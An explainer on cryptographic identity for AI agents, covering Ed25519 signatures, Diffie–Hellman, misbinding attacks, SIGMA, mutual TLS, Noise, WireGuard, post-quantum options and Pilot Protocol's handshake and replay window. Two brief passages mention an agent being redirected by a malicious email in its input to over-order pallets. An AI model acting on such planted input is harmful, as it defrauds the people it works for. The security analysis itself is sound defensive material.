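# Cryptographic identity for AI agents: signed handshakes, mutual trust and what they do not prevent

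## Keys, agents and overlay networks

Cryptographic identity lets one AI agent check, over a network, which digital key another agent holds. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, including network connections. Its identity consists of two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. Websites have relied on the same kind of mathematics since the 1990s, and the newer difficulty is that AI agents now hold the keys.

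Suppose agent A, run by a furniture wholesaler, has to ask agent B, run by a freight company, to collect forty pallets on Thursday. The two agents have never exchanged a message, and their companies share no login system. The wholesaler wants the order to reach the freight company's agent and not an impostor. The freight company wants to be sure the order came from the wholesaler before it sends a truck. Neither company wants anyone along the way to read or change the order.

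### The attacker in the middle

Messages between A and B travel over cables, routers and wireless links that neither company controls. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for engineers who write internet standards, sets out the usual assumption that an attacker controls nearly all of such a path. The attacker can read every packet, remove or alter packets, and inject forged ones that appear to come from a trusted machine. The attacker can also record a genuine message and send it again later, which is called a replay and doesn't require understanding the message. If B's software accepts a replayed order, the freight company sends two trucks instead of one.

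Rescorla and Korver also assume that nobody has broken into the machines at either end, since a protocol can do little for a party whose computer the attacker runs. Protocol designers usually add that the attacker cannot break the primitives, meaning the basic algorithms for signing, key agreement and encryption. Even then, a protocol can fail because its designer combined sound algorithms badly. The guarantees of a signed handshake or an encrypted tunnel apply to this attacker and depend on these two assumptions. The assumption about the end machines is more demanding for an agent than for a web server, because a hostile document in an agent's input can redirect it without anyone breaking into the machine.

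### Signatures

Pilot Protocol, the main example in what follows, signs with Ed25519. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519 in full. The private key is 32 random bytes. The software runs them through a hash function, which scrambles any input into an output of fixed length, and half of the result gives a secret number s. The public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and sG means G added to itself s times. Computing P from s is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P with an ordinary computer.

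To sign a message M, the software hashes M together with the other half of the scrambled private key, which gives a number r. It then computes

R = rG, h = hash(R, P, M), S = r + h·s

with the last sum taken modulo a large fixed prime. The signature is R and S, 32 bytes each, so 64 bytes in all. A verifier who has the 32-byte public key, the message and the signature recomputes h and checks whether SG equals R + hP. (The full specification multiplies both sides by 8, for technical reasons.) For a genuine signature the two sides must agree, because SG = (r + hs)G = rG + h(sG) = R + hP. Changing a single letter of the message changes h, and the check fails. A forger who does not know s has no practical way to find an S that fits.

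Verification takes a public key, a message and a signature, and checks whether the signature is valid. A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes. It doesn't show when, for whom or why they signed unless the message includes that information. Ed25519 needs no fresh randomness for each signature, so signing the same message twice with the same key gives the same 64 bytes. A signature that an attacker records today will still verify next year. To prevent such reuse, protocols have the parties sign something new each time, such as a nonce, a value that must not repeat.

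An agent's long-lived signing pair is its identity key.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

Signing the order does not keep it confidential. For that, A and B need a shared secret key, which they can agree on only over the attacker's network. Diffie–Hellman key agreement lets them agree on a key this way, and small numbers are enough to show how.

Both sides start from two public numbers, the prime 29 and the base 2. Agent A's software picks a secret number, 5, and sends the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 29, which is 3. Agent B's software picks 12 and sends the remainder of 2¹², which is 7. A's side raises the 7 it received to the power 5 and takes the remainder, which is 16. B's side raises 3 to the power 12 and also gets 16, because both have computed 2⁶⁰ modulo 29. A listener has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7, and has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3.

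With 28 possible exponents, that takes a moment. *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, Hamburg and Turner, 2016) describes X25519, a version that replaces powers with multiplication on an elliptic curve and has 2²⁵¹ possible secrets. The function takes a 32-byte private value and a 32-byte public value and returns 32 bytes. Each side runs it on 32 random bytes and a standard starting point, sends the result to the other side, and then runs it again on the same random bytes and the result it received. Langley and colleagues estimate that breaking X25519 takes slightly under 2¹²⁸ operations. A large enough quantum computer would break both X25519 and Ed25519, so the assumption that the primitives are unbreakable would not hold against one.

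The guarantee covers only an attacker who listens without altering packets. An attacker who can alter them can also pick a secret, say 9, and replace both the 3 and the 7 in transit with 19, the remainder of 2⁹. A's software then computes 21 and B's computes 20. The attacker can compute both numbers, then use them to decrypt each message, read it, and encrypt it again for the other side. Neither side can detect the swap from the arithmetic. To prevent this attack, each side signs its Diffie–Hellman value with its identity key, which makes the exchange a signed handshake. The Diffie–Hellman key pairs are usually ephemeral, meaning that the software makes them for one session or a short period and then discards them.

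### From the secret to protected messages

Encryption algorithms expect uniformly random keys, but the secret number that Diffie–Hellman produces is not a uniformly random string. Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, give a standard two-step conversion. The "extract" step hashes the secret, together with an optional non-secret random value called a salt, into a short key that looks random. The "expand" step hashes that key with a label, called info, into as many output keys as the protocol needs. The outputs look random to anyone without the secret, and different labels yield unrelated keys, so one handshake can supply a key for each purpose. HKDF concentrates the unpredictability in its input but adds none, so it cannot make up for a weak secret.

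The label can also carry context, such as the identities of the two parties. This matters because, as Langley and colleagues warn, several different public keys lead to the same X25519 secret. A protocol that treats knowledge of the secret as proof of owning a particular public key may therefore be open to subtle attacks unless the protocol also includes the public keys in the derivation.

What comes out is the session key, and the agents use it for authenticated encryption, which hides a message and also detects any change to it. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, defines the operation by four inputs:

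- the secret key, 32 bytes long in the common algorithm AES-256-GCM
- a nonce, normally 12 bytes
- the plaintext
- associated data, such as an address header, which stays readable but which nobody can alter unnoticed

The output is the ciphertext. The receiver runs the reverse operation and gets either the original plaintext or a single result, FAIL. If an attacker flips bits to try to turn forty pallets into ninety, B rejects the order.

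The guarantee depends on never using a nonce twice under the same key, which a counter is enough to ensure. A single repeat under AES-GCM leaks information about both messages and can let an attacker forge new ones. McGrew's definition also doesn't cover replay. A recorded ciphertext will decrypt correctly again if it is resent, unless the receiving software tracks the nonces it has already accepted.

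### Why agents strain older identity systems

This mathematics does not depend on what holds the key, but identity systems do, because they were suited to people and servers. A person logs in with something they are, have or know, all tied to one body. A server usually has a stable name and an operator who maintains it for years.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 technical, regulatory and industry sources, explains why agents match neither picture. An agent may start up for a single tool call and shut down before an ordinary login session would expire. Anyone with access to its files can copy it, including its model and credentials, and no cryptographic test can distinguish the copy from the original. It has no fingerprint or face, and often no device of its own. Its behaviour cannot identify it either, because the same prompt can lead to different actions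 on different runs. It also has no legal personality, so it acts on the authority of a person or an organisation. When B's software receives the pallet order, the freight company has to consider both the agent that sent it and the wholesaler who will pay.

Many companies have so far run their agents on existing credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to call online services. If ten agents share one key, the service cannot tell from the key which of them placed an order.

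Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that a central registrar suits agents badly. It presupposes a trusted authority and a single lasting endpoint, but people can fork, clone and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that do not trust one another. They prefer identifiers that an agent or its operator can create from the agent's own public key without asking anyone else. This does not by itself help with copying, because anyone who copies the private key also copies the identifier.

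Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity for agents needs a design from first principles, but their own evidence suggests that authentication alone needs a less drastic change. They rate SPIFFE, a standard for issuing short-lived credentials to running programs, as ready for production, and report that the payments company Block already uses it in production. Engineers seem able to handle agents' short lives and lack of physical bodies with existing tools, but the problems that arise when agents are copied or act on someone else's behalf look harder.

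### Four questions that a key seems to answer at once

People often call an agent "verified" without saying what anyone verified. Rescorla and Korver describe the same ambiguity in telephone calls. They write that a caller can be fairly sure of reaching the right person, or at least someone at that number. Verifying an agent's public key similarly shows only that the other party controls the key. In the telephone example, without caller ID, the person who answers learns nothing about who is calling. Two agents each need to check the other, which is called mutual authentication.

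In the pallet case the freight company has four things to find out:

- Which key is at the other end? B's software can settle this by checking a signature on fresh data.
- Who controls that key? It may be the wholesaler, a thief who copied it, or a stranger who registered under a similar name. The signature is equally valid in every case, so the link between key and company has to come from somewhere else.
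- What may the holder do? The wholesaler's agent might have permission to book a truck but not to look at other customers' shipments.
- Does the holder behave well? An agent with the right key, the right owner and the right permissions can still order four hundred pallets because a malicious email in its input told it to.

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the next. On the last, Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent with flawless credentials can act outside its mandate as soon as authentication ends. Ramil and colleagues use slightly different categories: code, behaviour, keys and delegation. Knowing which model an agent runs is useful mostly as evidence of how it is likely to behave, so it belongs with the question about behaviour.

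### The overlay and the internet beneath it

On the ordinary internet, A's machine sends a packet to the IP address of B's machine, and routers pass it along. That works poorly if B's machine sits behind an office router with no public address, or changes address whenever it moves. An overlay network adds a second layer of addresses and rules. Software on A's machine takes a packet bearing B's overlay address, puts it inside an ordinary internet packet, and sends that to wherever B's machine is, where matching software unwraps it. The routers in between handle only the outer packet. Both machines' normal internet connections keep working as before.

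*Pilot Protocol* (Teodor, 2026), an experimental draft rather than an adopted standard, specifies an overlay of this kind for AI agents. Each agent has a 48-bit virtual address, and its traffic travels inside UDP, one of the internet's two main transport protocols. The design uses Ed25519 for identity and X25519, HKDF and AES-256-GCM for encryption. It also adds a registry of public keys and a procedure for two agents to approve each other before they communicate.

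## How a signed handshake proves who holds a key

A signature on the pallet order proves only that the holder of A's key once signed it. An attacker can replay the signed order, and the signature will still be valid. B needs to verify that the key holder is at the other end of the connection now, and that the rest of the messages come from the same holder.

### A signed challenge

B's software can rule out a recording by sending A a nonce, say 32 random bytes, and asking A to sign it. Engineers call this challenge–response. B's software picks a different nonce for each exchange, so a valid signature must be new, and a recording of an earlier exchange won't work.

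A's software should not sign the nonce alone, because whoever sends the challenge chooses the bytes and could choose ones that spell out an order. Protocols avoid this by adding a fixed label in front of the nonce before it is signed, which marks the signature as only a reply to a challenge.

The signature should also cover the recipient's name. Suppose E, an agent run by a rival wholesaler, tells B that it is A, and B sends a nonce. E opens a separate conversation with A under its own name, sends B's nonce as its own challenge, and forwards A's signature to B. The signature is genuine and covers B's fresh nonce, so B accepts E as A. If A had signed the nonce together with the name of the agent it was answering, B would have seen E's name in the signed message and ended the handshake.

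Even then, B knows only that A was present to sign the challenge. An attacker on the path can let the challenge and reply through unchanged, then alter a later message from forty pallets to four hundred. A and B need a session key to protect the messages that follow the handshake.

### Diffie–Hellman without signatures

A's software sends an ephemeral public key X and keeps the matching secret x, while B's sends Y and keeps y. A can then compute a secret K from x and Y, and B can compute the same K from y and X. If E controls the path between them, it can intercept X and send its own public key Z to B in A's name, then intercept Y and send Z to A in B's name. E then shares one key with A and another with B, as in the earlier example with small numbers.

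Authenticated encryption does not expose this man-in-the-middle attack, because each message does come from a party that holds the key. A signed challenge inside the encrypted channel does not expose it either, because E can decrypt B's nonce, re-encrypt it for A, and relay A's signature to B the same way. Naming the recipient in the signed message does not help this time, because A treats the other end as B and therefore names B, as B expects.

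The signature has to cover something that differs between the two halves of E's relay, such as the ephemeral keys. A's half uses X and Z, and B's half uses Z and Y.

### Signing one's own ephemeral key

The smallest repair is for each agent to sign the ephemeral key it sends. Here sig_A(X) stands for a signature on X made with A's identity key:

```
A → B:  X
B → A:  Y, B, sig_B(Y)
A → B:  A, sig_A(X)
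```

E can no longer pass Z off as A's, because it cannot produce A's signature on Z. As long as each side has the other's true public key, from a certificate or a registry, E cannot compute K.

E can still interfere with the names. Suppose E has its own account with the freight company and its own genuine identity key. It lets the first two messages pass and replaces the last one:

```
A → B:  X
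B → A:  Y, B, sig_B(Y)
A → E:  A, sig_A(X)        (E intercepts this)
E → B:  E, sig_E(X)
```

X is public, so E can sign it without knowing x. B's software finds E's signature valid and records a session with E. A's software has already checked B's signature and records a session with B. A and B derive the same K because no one changed X or Y. A correctly believes that it shares K with B, but B mistakenly believes that the other copy belongs to E.

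E never learns K, because computing it requires x or y. It therefore cannot read or change messages, and from here on it only forwards packets. But if A now sends a prepaid voucher for the freight on forty pallets, B's software decrypts the voucher, finds it intact, and credits it to E's account. Diffie, Van Oorschot and Wiener, who discovered the attack, gave a similar example in *Authentication and authenticated key exchanges* (1992), in which a bank customer's electronic cash is credited to someone else's account.

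Krawczyk (2003), in *SIGMA*, calls this identity misbinding. He distinguishes three requirements for a key exchange: each side can verify who the other is, no third party learns the key, and the two sides agree on who shares it. Designers often overlook the last, which he calls consistency. For agents, the name recorded for a session may decide whose account pays and which permissions apply, so a wrong name can do damage even when the encryption is perfect.

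### Covering both ephemeral keys

Signing only one's own ephemeral key has another weakness. Suppose an attacker learns x for a single old session, perhaps from a crash report. It can then send X and the recorded sig_A(X) to any other agent and complete a handshake as A, as often as it likes, without ever having A's identity key. Krawczyk's remedy is to put something fresh from the other side under each signature, either a nonce or the other side's ephemeral key:

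```
A → B:  X
B → A:  Y, B, sig_B(X, Y)
A → B:  A, sig_A(Y, X)
```

B's software generates a new Y for each handshake, so an old signature from A can't be reused. Misbinding is still possible. E replaces A's last message with its own name and sig_E(Y, X), and B again records a session with E. Krawczyk calls this version of the protocol BADH, for "badly authenticated DH".

### Station-to-Station and SIGMA

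Diffie and his co-authors designed the Station-to-Station protocol, or STS, to stop misbinding. Each side encrypts its signature under K before sending it, so A's last message becomes its name followed by the encrypted sig_A(Y, X). E does not know K, so it can't encrypt its own signature the same way.

Krawczyk found a way around this without breaking any cryptography. Suppose the registry lets E list A's public key as its own without proving that it holds the private key. E leaves the encrypted signature alone and changes only the name in front of it from A to E. B's software looks up E's public key, gets A's, and finds the signature valid. Encrypting the name as well doesn't reliably help, because some encryption modes combine the plaintext with a stream of pseudorandom bits. Unless the encryption also detects changes, E can turn an encrypted "A" into an encrypted "E" by flipping the right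 bits.

Other repairs failed too. One STS variant adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. The MAC covers the signature but not the name, so the same registration trick works. Even requiring proof of possession at registration may not be enough. Blake-Wilson and Menezes showed that an attacker can wait for A's last message, then construct a new RSA key pair under which A's signature is valid. Ed25519 makes such a key hard to find because it hashes the signer's public key together with the message. Photuris, an early proposal for securing internet traffic, included K itself in the signed data. With RSA, E can recover the signed hash from A's signature and sign it with its own key.

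In each of these designs, B gets a valid signature and separate proof that somebody knows the session key, but nothing firmly connects the key to a name. Krawczyk describes two ways to make that connection. In the first, a protocol standardised by ISO, each party includes the recipient's name in what it signs, so B signs X, Y and "A", and A signs Y, X and "B". To make B record a session with E, the attacker would have to get B to sign "E", and A's software would detect the wrong name. The attack would still work if each party signed its own name instead.

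SIGMA, short for "sign and MAC", leaves the signatures as they were and adds a MAC on the sender's own name:

```
A → B:  X
B → A:  Y, B, sig_B(X, Y), mac(B)
A → B:  A, sig_A(Y, X), mac(A)
```

Both sides derive the MAC key from K separately from the session key, which protects later traffic, so that an attacker learns nothing about the session key from the tags. To take A's place, E now has to produce mac(E), which requires the MAC key, and E cannot compute that key without x or y. Registering A's public key under E's own name therefore doesn't help. The signatures prevent an attacker from substituting the ephemeral keys, and the MACs tie the resulting key to the two names.

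This division of labour lets each side sign without knowing the other's name. In the SIGMA-I variant, B encrypts its name, signature and MAC, and A does the same only after checking B's. A passive listener learns neither name. An active attacker can learn B's name by posing as a new customer, but it cannot learn A's, because A does not send its name until B has proved its identity. A four-message variant, SIGMA-R, protects B's name from active attackers instead of A's. No protocol can hide both names from an active attacker, because one side has to identify itself first.

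SIGMA also largely avoids leaving proof that A and B communicated. Under the ISO protocol, A signs B's name, and B could show that signature to a third party. If the freight company wants evidence for a billing dispute, A should sign the order itself. Krawczyk also argues that undeniable signatures belong in the application, where the signer knows what it is committing to.

### Lowe's levels of authentication

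The stages so far all authenticate something, and Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, defined a scale for saying how much. Suppose B's software completes a run of the protocol, apparently with A, and holds session data t, such as the two ephemeral keys. Write end(B, A, t) for that event, and start(A, B, t) for A taking part in a run apparently with B on the same data. Each level says what must have happened on A's side whenever end(B, A, t) occurs:

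- Aliveness: start(A, C, t′) for some C and some t′. A has run the protocol at some time, with anyone.
- Weak agreement: start(A, B, t′) for some t′. A has run it, apparently with B.
- Non-injective agreement: start(A, B, t). A has run it apparently with B, and both have the same data.
- Injective agreement: start(A, B, t), and no other run has completed with the same t. One run by A can't account for two completed runs by B.

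The claim that a protocol "authenticates" agents is incomplete unless it specifies which of Lowe's levels of authentication the protocol meets. In *Bridging Theory and Practice*, Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026) reviewed 53 recent studies that checked protocols with automated provers. They classified only six as verifying one of Lowe's levels by name, and 25 as verifying "authentication" or "mutual authentication".

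If A's signature does not name its recipient, B gets only aliveness, meaning evidence that A signed those bytes at some point, perhaps for somebody else. If A signs B's challenge without naming B, B still gets only aliveness, but also knows that A was active recently. Unsigned Diffie–Hellman gives B no evidence that A took part. If each side signs only its own ephemeral key, B gets aliveness, but A's signature may be a year old.

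Signing both ephemeral keys does not give the protocol weak agreement, because misbinding is still possible. In the attack above, A completed a run with B, but B recorded E as its peer. E can also reverse the mismatch when A sets out to contact E, by relaying A's messages to B so that B records A while A records E. STS reaches injective agreement only if the registry prevents E from listing someone else's key, and even then Krawczyk knew of no proof that STS was secure. The ISO protocol and SIGMA give B injective agreement in general.

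In SIGMA, A gets a slightly weaker guarantee than B because A finishes first. When A sends its last message, B does not yet know who A is, and an attacker could drop that message. A knows that B took part with these ephemeral keys and will not record anyone else as the peer for K, but A cannot know that B has recorded A until B replies. For protocols that need this confirmation, Krawczyk suggests a fourth message, a short acknowledgement protected by the MAC key.

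Lowe's scale also places very different protocols at the same level. Two parties can agree on data without agreeing on names, so Wilson, Asplund and Johansson (2023), in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, add one-way versions of non-injective and injective agreement. These guarantee that A ran the protocol on the same data, but not necessarily with B. On their scale, signing both ephemeral keys gives one-way injective agreement, well above aliveness. A signed challenge also gives one-way injective agreement, for the nonce it covers.

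### Forward secrecy

Someone who steals A's identity key can sign as A from then on, but forward secrecy prevents the thief from decrypting sessions recorded before the theft. As Tudorache and colleagues state it, if the two sides used a session key at time t₁ and a long-term key leaks at a later time t₂, the attacker still does not know the session key.

Signed Diffie–Hellman has this property because the identity key only signs, and K comes entirely from x and y. The older alternative lacks it because A picks a session key and encrypts it to B's long-term public key, so anyone who obtains B's private key can decrypt every recorded session set up this way.

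According to Krawczyk, forward secrecy requires both sides to pick new ephemeral secrets for each session, erase them once they have computed K, and keep nothing that could be used to recompute them, such as an old state of the random number generator. Software that reuses an ephemeral secret x for a day has no forward secrecy for that day's sessions until it erases x. Agents may break the erasure rule by accident, because operators often save snapshots of running machines to restore later, and a snapshot taken during a handshake contains x.

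### Mutual TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, follows SIGMA closely. The client sends an ephemeral key and the server replies with its own. Both sides encrypt the rest of the handshake. The server sends a certificate, which links its name to a public key, then a signature in a message called CertificateVerify and a MAC in a message called Finished. The signature covers a hash of the whole handshake so far, including both ephemeral keys and the certificate. The MAC key comes from the Diffie–Hellman secret.

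A web browser normally replies with its own Finished message, without proving its identity. In mutual TLS, the server requests a certificate, and the client sends its own Certificate and CertificateVerify before Finished. The client's signature also covers the server's certificate, so mutual TLS has both of Krawczyk's repairs, a signature over the recipient's identity and a MAC that depends on the shared secret. Signing the whole exchange also covers the choice of algorithms, so an attacker can't delete the stronger options from one side's list undetected.

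With server-only TLS, the wholesaler's agent can verify that it has reached the freight company, but the freight company's software can't identify the caller until it receives a password or token later. Wilson and colleagues note that weak agreement cannot hold in that setting, because the server has no client identity to agree on. They also report that an earlier formal analysis of a TLS 1.3 draft, by Cremers and colleagues, proved only one-way non-injective agreement. Ruling out replayed sessions would require a proof of injective agreement, though the weaker result doesn't show that an attacker can replay them.

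### Noise and WireGuard

The Noise Protocol framework, a kit for building handshakes, reaches the same end without signatures. Each agent's identity key is itself a Diffie–Hellman key pair, which Noise calls static, and the agent proves possession by using it in a calculation that nobody else can do. The pattern called XX takes three messages:

```
A → B:  e
B → A:  e, ee, s, es
A → B:  s, se
```

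An "e" stands for a new ephemeral public key and an "s" for a static one. Each two-letter token stands for a Diffie–Hellman calculation using one of A's keys, written first, and one of B's, so "es" combines A's ephemeral key with B's static key.

In the earlier example, with prime 29 and base 2, A's ephemeral secret is 5 and its public value is 3, while B's are 12 and 7, so "ee" gives both sides 16. Suppose B also has a static secret of 3, with public value 8. For "es", A's software raises 8 to the power 5 and B's raises 3 to the power 3, and both get 27. An impostor who knows only B's public value of 8 cannot get 27 without working out the secret behind it. If A's static secret is 10, its public value is 9. For "se", A raises 7 to the power 10 and B raises 9 to the power 12, and both get 24. Both sides hash 16, 27 and 24 together to make the session keys, so their keys match only if each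 side holds the secret for the static public key it presented.

Noise also keeps a running hash of everything sent and received, and authenticates that hash with each encrypted part of the handshake. If E tries to replace A's static key in the last message, decryption fails. The two sides therefore agree on each other's keys, but they may still disagree about names. Noise leaves the application to decide whether a key is acceptable, and if a registry lists one key under two names, B may pick the wrong name. Designers can prevent this by including both sides' names in the hash at the start, through an input called the prologue.

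When A already knows B's static key, the pattern IK needs only two messages:

```
A → B:  e, es, s, ss
B → A:  e, ee, se
```

In the IK handshake, A can encrypt its static key, and even some data, in the first message, but that message has weaker protection. It contains nothing fresh from B, so an attacker can replay it, and anyone who later steals B's static key can decrypt it. Its proof of A's identity also relies on "ss", a calculation between the two static keys that either holder can do. A thief with B's static key could therefore send B a first message that appears to come from A, which cryptographers call key-compromise impersonation. This would not work against a signed handshake, because B's key cannot produce A's signature. The thief also could not complete the IK handshake, because the later "se" calculation needs either A's static secret or B's new ephemeral one.

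WireGuard, a widely used encrypted tunnel (Donenfeld, 2017, *WireGuard*), uses IK. Donenfeld's later paper on the Linux implementation (2017) gives an engineering reason for accepting "ss" in the first message. WireGuard allocates all its memory when the operator configures it and lets only authenticated packets change that memory, so the receiver must be able to authenticate even the first packet. To stop replays, that packet carries an encrypted timestamp, and the receiver ignores the packet unless the timestamp is newer than the last one it accepted from the same peer.

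The responder still cannot tell from the first packet whether the initiator has the new session key. According to WireGuard's documentation, the responder therefore sends no data until it receives a packet encrypted with that key, and an initiator with no data to send sends an empty packet. *A Mechanised Cryptographic Proof of the WireGuard Virtual Private Network Protocol* (Lipp, Blanchet and Bhargavan, 2019) presents the first machine-checked cryptographic proof of the whole protocol, produced with the proof assistant CryptoVerif. The proof covers properties including mutual authentication, forward secrecy and resistance to misbinding and replay. It applies to WireGuard's exact sequence of messages, so it does not cover a design that borrows only WireGuard's algorithms.

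| Handshake | Messages | Identity hiding | Forward secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station-to-Station | 3 | None, names travel in the clear | Yes |
| SIGMA-I | 3 | Initiator hidden from active attackers, responder from listeners only | Yes |
| SIGMA-R | 4 | Responder hidden from active attackers, initiator from listeners only | Yes |
| Mutual TLS 1.3 | 3 rounds of messages | Certificates hidden as in SIGMA-I, though the first message often shows the server's name | Yes, except in some resumed sessions |
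| Noise XX | 3 | As in SIGMA-I | Yes |
| Noise IK | 2 | Responder's key never sent; initiator's key readable to anyone who later steals the responder's | Yes, except for the first message; weaker for the responder's data until it hears back |

XX or mutual TLS fits better when two agents meet for the first time, because neither needs to know the other's key in advance. IK suits a network where A has already looked up B's key.

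### Quantum attackers

All of these handshakes use elliptic curves or similar mathematics, which a large quantum computer would break. Confidentiality is at risk first, because an attacker can record a session today, including X and Y, and keep it until a machine can recover x from X. The attacker can then compute K and decrypt every message. Forward secrecy does not prevent this, because it assumes that the attacker has to steal a key, and this attacker calculates the ephemeral secret directly.

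A handshake signature only has to resist forgery until the handshake is over. Someone who learns to forge Ed25519 signatures in 2035 cannot insert themselves into a session that ended in 2026. It is more urgent to protect signatures that people will still rely on in 2035 and identity keys that nobody plans to replace before then.

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), which describes a quantum-resistant policy system for agents, cites draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST. The guidance recommends deprecating Diffie–Hellman, elliptic-curve key agreement and EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) by 2030 and retiring them by 2035. NIST published replacements in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

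In ML-KEM, unlike in Diffie–Hellman, only one side makes a key pair. A's software generates a one-time pair and sends the public half to B. B's software uses it to produce a random secret and a ciphertext, then returns the ciphertext. Only A's private half can recover the secret from it. In a hybrid exchange, the two sides run both X25519 and ML-KEM and derive the session key from both secrets. An attacker has to break both to get the session key, so a flaw in ML-KEM, the newer algorithm, would not be enough on its own. The main drawback is that ML-KEM sends more data. In the common version, ML-KEM-768, the public key is 1,184 bytes and the ciphertext is 1,088, compared with 32 bytes each way for X25519.

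Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSH had all switched to such hybrids by default before 2026, so an agent that connects through up-to-date TLS software may already use one. Its signatures will usually still be classical, because ML-DSA signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, and replacing classical signatures is less urgent.

Noise handshakes are harder to convert. ML-KEM can replace the "ee" calculation, but it has no counterpart to "ss", in which two static keys produce a secret before B has sent anything. WireGuard instead lets operators add a symmetric key that both sides already share. This protects recorded traffic against a quantum computer if the operators can deliver the key to both machines in secret.

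## Pilot Protocol's handshake and encrypted tunnel, step by step

Pilot Protocol makes the smallest fix to Diffie–Hellman, with each side signing only the ephemeral key it sends. On its own, this fix still allows replayed handshakes and identity misbinding. Pilot also authenticates the sender's ID in every encrypted packet, which limits what an attacker can gain from either attack.

Teodor set out the current design in revision 01 of an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards. The revision dates from 6 April 2026 and expired on 8 October, apparently without a successor. Pilot Protocol's documentation site names the draft as the authoritative description of the packet format. The working software, written in Go, differs from it in places. The documentation of the package that runs the handshake,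 *keyexchange* (2026), covers version 1.10.0, released on 12 May 2026.

On each machine, a background program called the daemon holds the keys, runs the handshakes and encrypts the traffic. The agent does no cryptography itself and passes messages to the daemon through a local connection. Below, A and B each stand for an agent and its daemon.

### The signed frame

Every packet between daemons starts with four letters that identify its type. PILA marks a signed key exchange, PILK an unsigned one, PILS an encrypted packet and PILT a plaintext packet. A PILA frame has five fields:

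| Bytes | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 4 | The letters PILA |
| 4–7 | 4 | Sender's node ID |
| 8–39 | 32 | Sender's X25519 public key |
| 40–71 | 32 | Sender's Ed25519 public key |
| 72–135 | 64 | Ed25519 signature |

The lengths add up to 136 bytes. The node ID is the part of a virtual address that identifies one agent within a network. The signature covers 40 bytes: the word "auth", the node ID and the X25519 key. That word marks the signature's purpose, whereas Pilot's signed approval messages start with "handshake:".

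The handshake consists of one such frame in each direction. With P_A and P_B for the Ed25519 public keys, it looks like this:

```
A → B:  A, X, P_A, sig_A("auth", A, X)
B → A:  B, Y, P_B, sig_B("auth", B, Y)
```

Neither frame depends on the other, so both daemons can send at once. Because UDP sometimes loses packets, the Go daemon repeats its frame every four seconds until it can decrypt something from the other side. It gives up after five repeats.

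B's daemon fetches the public key that the registry lists for A's node ID, because E could put its own public key in the frame as P_A and sign with the matching private key. The daemon accepts the frame only if the fetched key matches P_A and the signature is valid. The Go implementation then keeps the fetched key for later handshakes.

As long as the registry's records are correct, these checks prevent the basic man-in-the-middle attack.

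### The session key

Both daemons compute the shared secret K from the exchanged X25519 keys and run HKDF:

```
PRK = HMAC-SHA256(empty salt, K)
key = HMAC-SHA256(PRK, "pilot-tunnel-v1" followed by the byte 01)
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a hash function that takes a key as well as an input. Its output is 32 bytes, the key length AES-256-GCM needs, so one "expand" step is enough. Teodor requires the software to erase K, PRK and the derived key material from memory once the cipher is ready.

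The HKDF step is fairly new. *Zero-Dependency Encryption*, an article on Pilot Protocol's website, describes a simpler design that uses K itself as the AES key. The project's *IETF Internet-Drafts* lists HKDF among the topics the specification covers as of revision 01.

A and B derive the session key from only K and the fixed label. They don't include their names, their public keys or a random value from either side, so the same two X25519 keys always produce the same session key. They also use that key for traffic in both directions. The tunnel's safety therefore depends heavily on how often the daemons replace their X25519 keys.

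### The encrypted packet

Suppose A's pallet order is 100 bytes long. A's daemon puts a 34-byte header in front of it, with the source and destination addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers. It encrypts the header and the order together and sends a packet of 170 bytes:

| Field | Length | Readable on the network |
|---|---|---|
| The letters PILS | 4 | Yes |
| Sender's node ID | 4 | Yes |
| Nonce | 12 | Yes |
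| Inner header | 34 | No |
| Order | 100 | No |
| Authentication tag | 16 | Yes, but it reveals nothing about the order |

B's daemon needs the sender ID to choose which session key to try. The ID is also the encryption's associated data, so the tag depends on it. If E changes the ID on A's packet to its own, B's daemon looks up the key it holds for E, which normally differs from A's. Even if the two keys were the same, the tag would no longer match.

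The readable ID reduces privacy. Teodor acknowledges that someone who only watches the network can work out which daemons are communicating. The destination address is encrypted, but the replies carry the other daemon's readable ID. If the two machines cannot reach each other directly, a relay forwards their packets with a header that identifies both sides. The handshake also exposes each agent's permanent Ed25519 key. Pilot hides neither identity, while SIGMA-I and mutual TLS hide both from passive listeners. An observer who sees A's traffic on an office network and later on a home network can link the two by the node ID.

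The 12-byte nonce consists of a random 4-byte prefix, which the daemon picks when a session starts, and an 8-byte counter. The counter starts at 0 and goes up by one with each packet. A and B encrypt under the same key and both start counting at 0, so without the prefix their first packets would have the same nonce. The chance that A and B pick the same prefix is one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion.

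### The replay window

Packets can overtake one another on the internet, so B's daemon cannot simply insist that every counter be higher than the last. Teodor requires a sliding window instead and recommends a size of 256. The daemon remembers the highest counter it has accepted and keeps a record of which recent counters it has already seen. If the highest so far is 1,000, it treats new arrivals as follows:

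- Counter 990, which has not arrived before: the daemon accepts the packet and marks 990 as seen.
- Counter 990 again: the daemon rejects the packet as a replay.
- Counter 700: the daemon rejects the packet because it is more than 256 behind, even if it never arrived before.
- Counter 1,003: the daemon accepts the packet and moves the window up, so anything below 747 is now too old.

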